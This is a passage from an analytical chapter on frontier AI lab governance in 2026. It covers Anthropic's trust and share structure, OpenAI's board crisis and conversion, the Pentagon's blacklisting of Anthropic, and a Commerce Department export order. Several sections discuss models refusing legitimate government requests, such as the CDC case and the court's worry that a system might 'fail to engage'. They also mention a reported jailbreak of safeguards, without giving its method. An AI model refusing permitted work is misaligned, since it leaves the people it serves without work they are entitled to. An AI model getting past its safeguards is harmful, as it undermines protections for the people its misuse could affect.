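In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would take the public purpose seriously. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as independent people with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Five classes of shares divide the remaining power and the profits:

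| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share; 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other directors | No |
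| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Anthropic introduced the Class F share with the share sale. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides, Financial Express reports. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A holders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Each founder also owns about 3.2% of Class A, which carries 1.6% of general votes, by Financial Express' figures. Together with the Class F votes, this gives the founders about 61% of general votes. They lose the Class F votes about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times.

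The trust's influence on a safety decision is indirect. Popular AI reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. To remove him, they would have to elect directors willing to do it. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that decisions about dangerous releases must go to the board.

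Empty seats can weaken the trust further. One of the trust's four board seats fell vacant in May 2026, and the trustees had not filled it by early October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reports that this left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the shareholders. Under the rules before the share sale, Amodei could break a tie.

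The trust should have five trustees, but the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston counted only three in a comment written before the share sale. He found that they covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI. Mowshowitz likewise sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, who have since elected their own successors for one-year terms.

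### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's stockholders could at first amend its Long-Term Benefit Trust by supermajority, according to the lawyers who designed it. Writing in 2023, they called this power "a kind of failsafe" (quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*). Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, thinks this "kill switch" made the trust workable. He told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that trustees who know investors can remove them will back off from anything investors strongly oppose. Because loops found no trace of the power in the company's charter, it is probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

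The share sale seems to have moved this power towards insiders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' Class E votes cover what Popular AI calls "specified protections", so they could matter a good deal in such a dispute. Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees are safer from investor pressure than before, but they now depend on the founders and employees of the company they are supposed to oversee.

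Each Anthropic founder's stake is worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, although the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The Los Angeles Times says one of the murkier parts of the arrangement is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer committed to safety.

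It is just as hard to hold careless trustees to account. In a typical trust, the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who neglects the job. Anthropic's trust serves a purpose and has no beneficiaries, so its designers gave that right to the company and to groups of stockholders with large, long-standing holdings. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls this curious. Stockholders might sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue those who let the company release a dangerous but profitable model.

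### How OpenAI's board lost in 2023

OpenAI's directors once had more formal power than Anthropic's trustees have now. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled several for-profit subsidiaries, and its investors had agreed to limit their profits. The directors had a duty to serve the nonprofit's purpose, and no shareholder could vote them out. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

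Altman returned without a court or shareholder vote overruling the board. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, Gioino reports, and Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Many employees owned equity they had rarely been able to sell. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. Three months later, a sale of employee shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

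Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and supplied its compute. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without Microsoft's servers. The board could have refused to take Altman back, but it might have been left with an organisation that had no researchers and no compute.

Granovetter's argument fits these events well. The charter gave the board authority, but ties among Altman, the staff, Microsoft and other investors determined whether anyone would go along with its decision. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because the company cannot work without them and they also own a claim on its future profits. It speculates that the directors misjudged these groups partly because they were so far removed from OpenAI's daily work and its dependence on Microsoft.

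Money may not have been the employees' only motive. They might have trusted Altman, or resented a sudden decision that the board barely explained. Personal loyalty and equity are both ties in Granovetter's sense, but they call for different remedies. A lab could weaken the financial motive by paying its staff in cash instead of equity, but that wouldn't address personal loyalty.

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Strictly speaking, then, investors and staff did not overturn a safety decision, but they did stop the board from replacing the chief executive, a power a board needs to enforce a safety decision he opposes.

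### The conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and can appoint and remove every director. Attorneys general can go to court to hold a charity to its purpose, so those of California and Delaware were able to demand conditions before the change went ahead.

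Under the agreement with California, a Safety and Security Committee within the nonprofit can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures. It can also stop the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Delaware's attorney general announced that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. For those decisions, the condition removes the balancing of mission against returns that makes a public benefit corporation's duty so hard to enforce. It also gives an interested party outside the company, with no shares to protect, some means of enforcing that duty. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same power over it.

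The people who apply these rules are less separate than the rules imply, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

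Fried has the opposite worry from Aprill. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are hardly more constrained than the 2023 board was. He thinks the current directors, whom he says Altman selected, will probably do nothing drastic, but their successors might. If the agreement lowered the price of shares in a future sale, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it.

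Neither state's conditions removed the ties that decided the 2023 dispute. OpenAI's employees still own equity, and the company still needs other firms' compute. A committee that stopped a valuable release would have the legal authority to do so, as the board did when it dismissed Altman, but employees might again threaten to resign.

### Labs that answer to a founder or a parent company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose share sale this year concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times.

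Outside shareholders cannot make these founders cut back on safety tests, but they also cannot make them add any, and some investors want more caution. At Meta's annual meetings, activist shareholders raised children's safety for years while the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. Protecting someone from investors gives that person's views more weight, so it helps safety only if that person is more careful than the investors would be.

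Founder control did not stop Google from moving away from its ideals. When it sold shares to the public in 2004, it was known for the motto "Don't be evil". Seven years later, the Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving users about their privacy, as the Los Angeles Times recalls. Advertising revenue, employees' equity and the founders' own ambitions are more plausible explanations than fear of a takeover, because the founders controlled the shareholder votes throughout.

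### Does every such company drift towards profit?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and make it more profitable by running it in a "dirty" way. A shareholder with a few shares may prefer the clean company, but she knows her decision won't determine the outcome, so she sells. Directors who expect this adopt the dirty policy first, to keep the bidder away.

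Shares with unequal votes are one of the defences that Hart and Zingales discuss, and Anthropic's Class F share is a clear example. Anthropic told investors that its structure could hinder unwanted mergers and tender offers, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Its managers could delay a model and keep their jobs even if the share price fell. Investors bought the shares even though the draft prospectus also warned, according to The Straits Times, that Anthropic might act against their financial interests even in the long term.

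Research on companies owned by foundations, which are more common in Europe, gives this position some support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that such companies tend to be fairly profitable and that their owners can restrain the pursuit of short-term gains. They seem to do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from its managers and think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's overlapping boards make that distance harder to keep, and one-year terms may stop Anthropic's trustees from feeling like owners.

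The chapter reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that the labs guarded against shareholders when employees and suppliers were the greater threat. Class N shares carry almost no votes, for example, but a partner that supplies scarce compute can put pressure on Anthropic without voting. Interconnects' 2024 essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* similarly predicted that labs would need so much capital for new models that they would have to look normal to traditional investors or join a large technology company. Anthropic's share sale is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since the company raised the money with a structure it openly called novel.

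Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter add that people who protect a company's mission can also damage it. In an abstract reproduced by LexBlog, they call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and compare the AI labs with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Seven American states together sold nearly $1 billion of Unilever holdings, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion in the following months, though part of that fall may have had other causes. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli partner permanent rights, which the directors had tried to prevent.

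Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody knows how many of those researchers would have stayed if the board had never dismissed Altman. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety research, said on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was complaining about the company's priorities, which might have been much the same without the dismissal.

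If staff equity is the problem, a lab could change how it pays people. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers share awards that grow when the lab meets safety goals and shrink after accidents. But these awards usually run for three years, and some harms may take much longer to appear. Someone would also have to score the lab's safety, and a board that was itself drifting from the mission could score it generously. Alternatively, the lab could pay staff in cash, using money borrowed through bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Few investors with enough money to fund a frontier lab are likely to want such bonds.

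### Evidence that would separate the two positions

Anthropic's record cannot yet show whether its structure protects safety, because the founders who designed that structure also say they value caution. They might have chosen costly precautions, such as the training delay the company disclosed in November 2026, even in an ordinary company they controlled. A change of leadership would be more informative. If the structure protects safety, Anthropic should keep taking similarly costly precautions after most of the founders have left. If the drift theory is right, its precautions should weaken as it depends more on suppliers and on staff with valuable equity, even if the charter stays the same.

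An open conflict would test the drift theory more directly. If the theory is right and the directors elected by the trust hold back a profitable model against the founders' wishes, employees and suppliers will press for release until the directors give way or the founders and staff overrule the trust. But if nobody ever uses the power to overrule the trustees, it could be because everyone respects them or because they never attempt anything unpopular. To tell which, researchers would need board minutes, or the notices that Anthropic has to send the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. These could show which objections the trustees and their directors raised and which they dropped.

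Staff equity is easier to study now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Employees who have sold most of their shares have less to lose from a delayed release than colleagues who kept theirs. If the financial motive is strong, employees who kept their shares should be more likely to oppose a costly delay than those who sold, even when they do similar work and joined at about the same time. If both groups react alike, loyalty or shared beliefs would better explain their reaction.

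## What happens when a government objects to a lab's safety choice?

A charter can protect a lab's managers from shareholders, but not from a government that buys the lab's models, controls their export and can tell other companies to stop using them. In 2026 the US government used all of these powers on Anthropic, pushing the company in opposite directions. In March the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company insisted on two restrictions on how the military could use its Claude models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new Claude models because officials thought people could get around the models' safeguards.

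### How the Pentagon dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Officials raised no security objection to these terms at the time. They gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out this history, which neither side disputes.

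In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services. After that, letting Anthropic keep its two bans would have broken a general policy.

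Dario Amodei defended the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. As Claude's maker, Anthropic should know better than most whether it is reliable enough for weapons. Its case on surveillance is partly technical too, but Anthropic is also complaining that the law is out of date, and Congress has a better claim to settle that than a supplier does.

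Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon's partners from working with it, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Using that law would have implied that Claude was essential to national security, which contradicted the designation's premise that it was a danger. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government.

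Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and compute to Anthropic. At a hearing on 24 March, a government lawyer conceded that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, S&P Global reports. Anthropic's lawyer replied that more than 13 million people had read the post by then, and that an ordinary employee of a military contractor would take it literally.

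### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth made the designation official on 3 March under two laws. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems if an "adversary" might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert those systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add functions to it "or otherwise manipulate" it. The 2018 law could also extend the blacklist to civilian agencies after a review, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

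Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, as Beck (2026) reports in *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In San Francisco, it challenged both the designation under the 2010 law and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. In Washington, it asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the designation under the 2018 law.

Lin, who had the San Francisco case, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the government's measures while the case continued. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the ruling "a disgrace" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit left the designation under the 2018 law in force. The United States was by then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed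 a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the risk of courts managing how the military gets its AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 27 August Lin granted summary judgment, a decision without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and misused the 2010 law. By then government lawyers had largely abandoned their main technical argument, that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during an operation. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. They still argued that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what it had said in the press.

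Lin's order also lists events that are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei a revised contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos.

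In early September, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). The designation under the 2018 law still applied because Lin had ruled only on the 2010 law and the orders posted online, so Michael's statement did not defy the court.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the word "manipulate" broadly (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). On his reading, Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and its reasons for doing so do not matter under the 2018 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" should be read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously" and so cover only hostile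 or deceptive acts. Otherwise, she warned, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

The majority's technical point is stronger than the backdoor theory that the government dropped. Once Claude runs on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see how people use it. But Anthropic trains every new version, which affects what the model refuses to do. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch many such refusals but might miss one that appears only in unusual conditions.

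There is little evidence that this had already happened. The known case in Lin's order involves the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority relied on refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

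The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Katsas observed that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and excluded the company only after it refused a contract term. Lin looked at how far the government went beyond ending the contract. Both observations can be correct, because the refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude but not why Hegseth told military contractors to end even their nonmilitary business with Anthropic.

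On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to deny the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

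News reports up to the start of December 2026 mention no decision on the request. Until there is one, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government's case begins with accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on war and surveillance, and commanders answer to elected leaders. Anthropic's directors are unelected, so if they can forbid a use that the law permits, they exercise a public power without public consent. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, adds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

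There is also a practical argument against the bans. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. But an officer under attack cannot wait for a company to return a call. More suppliers would make the problem worse, since each might have its own bans and commanders would have to remember which ones apply to each system.

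Michael gave another reason on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He said the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons makers, so a product they may not use for weapons development puts that chain at risk (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). He described Anthropic's terms as also ruling out battlefield management. But according to Lin's order, Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, so Michael's description is broader than the disagreement that ended the talks.

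Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. Amodei said the company had never objected to any particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Turning down a job doesn't veto it if someone else is willing to do it, and Hegseth himself said that others were.

This reply weakens as more labs refuse. Only a few companies can build models as capable as Claude. If all of them banned the same use, the military could not get a model for it from anyone, and a handful of executives really would have set national policy. When only one lab refused, the government lost a supplier it liked but kept the rest.

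Even if the government is right about accountability, that only entitles it to buy from someone else or to ask Congress for the power to compel a sale. It can also reasonably keep Claude out of contractors' military work, since a weapon that depends on a contractor's copy of Claude has the same limits as one that depends on the Pentagon's copy. The designation under the 2018 law does roughly that. A ban on contractors using Claude for non-military work is much harder to justify.

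### What OpenAI signed instead

Late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). In July it published the limits in its military contracts. According to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), these rule out mass domestic surveillance, using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and high-stakes automated decisions.

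On paper, OpenAI seems to have won the limits that Anthropic was blacklisted for demanding. But Hegseth's January memo required every AI contract to allow any lawful use, so OpenAI's contract probably includes that clause too. If so, how much the limits restrain the Pentagon depends on who decides whether an operation counts as mass surveillance, or whether a model "directs" a weapon or only advises the person who does. OpenAI said in July that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

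In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI. The memo may still reflect the real difference between the companies, which is that Anthropic wanted to keep the final say over two uses, while OpenAI was apparently content with a promise.

Two rivals under the same government therefore responded differently to the same demand, which a simple version of the competition model does not predict. A defender of that model could attribute the difference to their commercial positions. Anthropic's refusal gave OpenAI an opening with a large customer, while Anthropic won over some of the public. Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile app downloads for the first time, according to the analytics firm Appfigures. But Amodei could not have counted on this public support when he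 refused, and the threat against him covered far more than one contract.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models, after officials learned of a reported way around their safeguards. The order relied on export controls, which treat giving a foreign national access as an export even inside the United States, so it applied to some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users worldwide, presumably because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality.

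The administration said it was worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic was more conciliatory in public. When access returned, it thanked users for their patience and promised to get better at telling real misuse from legitimate requests. Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" for technology their countries relied on.

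In the last week of June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the order. In a letter that Reuters saw, he said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He kept the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

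Anthropic announced several measures of its own:

- new filters on Fable 5 that block more cybersecurity tasks;
- access for the government to models and safeguards before release, so that it can evaluate them;
- information sharing about misuse and about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards;
- staff and resources for joint research with the government;
- a framework, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, for judging how serious a jailbreak is and how a developer should respond.

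The filters made the product worse for some paying customers. Anthropic warned that an older model, Opus 4.8, would handle some routine coding and debugging until the company reduced false alarms. Fox Business reports that it was not immediately clear which change or assurance persuaded officials to lift the order. Officials may have cared more about early access, which gave the government a view of future models, than about the filters, which dealt with models already on sale.

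The government had a stronger claim to judge the risk here than in the argument about autonomous weapons. Intelligence agencies may know which foreign hackers are looking for such a model and what they could do with it, and a lab usually doesn't. Anthropic's customers also may not demand protection for the victims of a cyberattack. But the order came after the models' release and cut off all users at once, including people who used the models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

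### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while the export order was in force. The government asked it to limit the first release. OpenAI offered the model only to vetted partners and postponed the full public launch. Sam Altman wrote on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", Sobhan reports.

A lab is formally free to refuse a request. But Altman had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, and that order was still in force when he posted. Lutnick lifted it four days later. OpenAI may have complied because it feared similar treatment, shared the government's concern, or wanted good relations with officials who were also its customers. Altman's remark suggests he was reluctant, but he was complaining about the process, so it is weak evidence of whether he thought the model was safe.

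### What the government's tools cost, and what rivals could learn

| Tool | How the government used it | Main cost to the lab | What the lab did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | The Pentagon demanded all lawful uses | The loss of an agreement worth up to $200 million | Refused |
| Blacklisting | The Pentagon excluded Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it | Lost business and a damaged reputation | Sued |
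| Export licence | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models | Both models off the market for more than two weeks, then stricter filters | Negotiated |
| Informal request | Officials asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 | A later public launch | Complied and complained |

The Pentagon agreement mattered little to Anthropic's finances. Its full value over two years is just over 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Blacklisting was a bigger threat. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that it could reduce 2026 revenue by between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the damage to Anthropic's reputation, and noted that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. But Anthropic could still have lost customers because of the exclusion while growing quickly overall.

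Some of those losses come from contractors who stop using Anthropic's products even where the Pentagon has no power to forbid them. National Law Review gives the example of a contractor whose personnel or accounting tool runs on Claude. It is unclear whether the tool counts as part of the contractor's military work, so the contractor may find it easier to drop Anthropic's products altogether.

The tools also differ in how easily a lab can contest them. Anthropic waited almost six months for Lin's final ruling on the designation, although her injunction gave it some protection after three weeks. The export order lasted only 18 days, so a lawsuit might well have outlasted it. A lab that receives an informal request has no order to challenge in court, and the public may never hear of the request. Informal requests are therefore the most attractive option for officials who want quick results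 and little scrutiny, especially when the lab knows what a refusal might lead to.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling could affect Anthropic's competitors too. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, any lab that sells to the government could face the same label, since all the leading labs train their models to refuse some tasks. National Law Review extends the reasoning to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. The shared risk helps explain why dozens of researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Anthropic in court, in a personal capacity, although their employers compete with it. Microsoft, which had built Claude into services for the Pentagon, filed its own brief about the cost of complying.

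The lesson of the June order was instead that a lab should talk to officials before it releases a powerful model. Two weeks after the order ended, OpenAI publicly backed federal testing of advanced models, though it may have held that view already or learned from its own experience with GPT-5.6. A lab that wants to avoid conflict with the government over both model releases and military contracts would show officials its models early and word its contracts as OpenAI did.

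That may not always work, because the two sets of demands can conflict. To satisfy the Commerce Department, Anthropic added filters that refuse more requests. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law, the Pentagon could treat such a refusal as a reason to exclude a supplier. Separate versions for government users make a conflict less likely, but the CDC's trouble with the commercial Claude shows that agencies do not always use them.

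The export order is clearer evidence of political embeddedness than the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic changed its safeguards and its plans for future releases within three weeks of the order, with no comparable change in its leadership or its rivals. The Pentagon also applied heavy pressure, but Anthropic kept its bans. The company's values could explain the difference, since officials wanted more caution in June and less in February. So could the immediate damage to its business, since the June order cut off every customer's access to its newest models. Separating these explanations would require a case in which a government threatened a lab's main products unless it weakened a safeguard.

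Anthropic's investors now share the risk of such conflicts. According to Nolan, the company's prospectus warns that the Pentagon dispute could harm its reputation however the courts rule, and she lists possible nationalisation among the other political risks. Anthropic was in effect telling investors that its positions on safety may provoke political retaliation, and that customers lost in the meantime may not come back even if a judge finds the retaliation illegal.

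## Who writes the rules under which labs compete?

The Pentagon's blacklist and the June export order each affected a single company. Most rules that affect a lab also apply to its rivals, and the leading labs help write them. The American sociologist Neil Fligstein argued in *Markets as Politics* (1996) that managers care more about keeping their company alive than about maximizing profit, so they look for ways to stop competition from becoming ruinous. To do this they need laws and shared understandings, which they work out with the state. The largest firms usually have the most influence on the result, and smaller challengers have to adapt or wait for a crisis that reopens the rules.

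### Four things a market needs

Fligstein thought a stable market needs property rights, governance structures, rules of exchange and conceptions of control. Frontier AI has some version of each, though several are still in dispute.

Property rights, in his sense, settle who has a claim on a company's profits. They include the charters and share classes of Anthropic and OpenAI. Two attorneys general helped shape OpenAI's by setting conditions on its conversion. Business partners have claims too. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its intellectual property until 2032, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, so it shares the cost when OpenAI holds a model back.

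Governance structures are the laws and informal practices that determine how firms may compete, cooperate and organise themselves. For the labs, these are mainly antitrust law and the new safety laws. Rules of exchange determine who may trade with whom and on what terms. Export controls do this directly, as Anthropic found in June, and so do product liability and the terms of government contracts.

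A conception of control is a shared belief about how a market works, which strategies succeed and who leads. It helps managers guess what a rival's move means and how to respond. For years the labs mostly agreed that more compute makes better models and that a lab has to stay near the front to have any influence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on them to "pace the frontier", or slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and Sam Altman agreed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown. The government and the leading firms still disagree about how this market should work, so the written rules matter more.

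### What binds the labs at the end of 2026

The European Union has the strictest general law. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can order a model off the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. But a lab can release a model without the Commission's approval, and it can launch elsewhere first. Critics complain that the Act delays Europeans' access to new models, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI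 safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publicity. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, so a lab has more reason to fear bad publicity than the fine.

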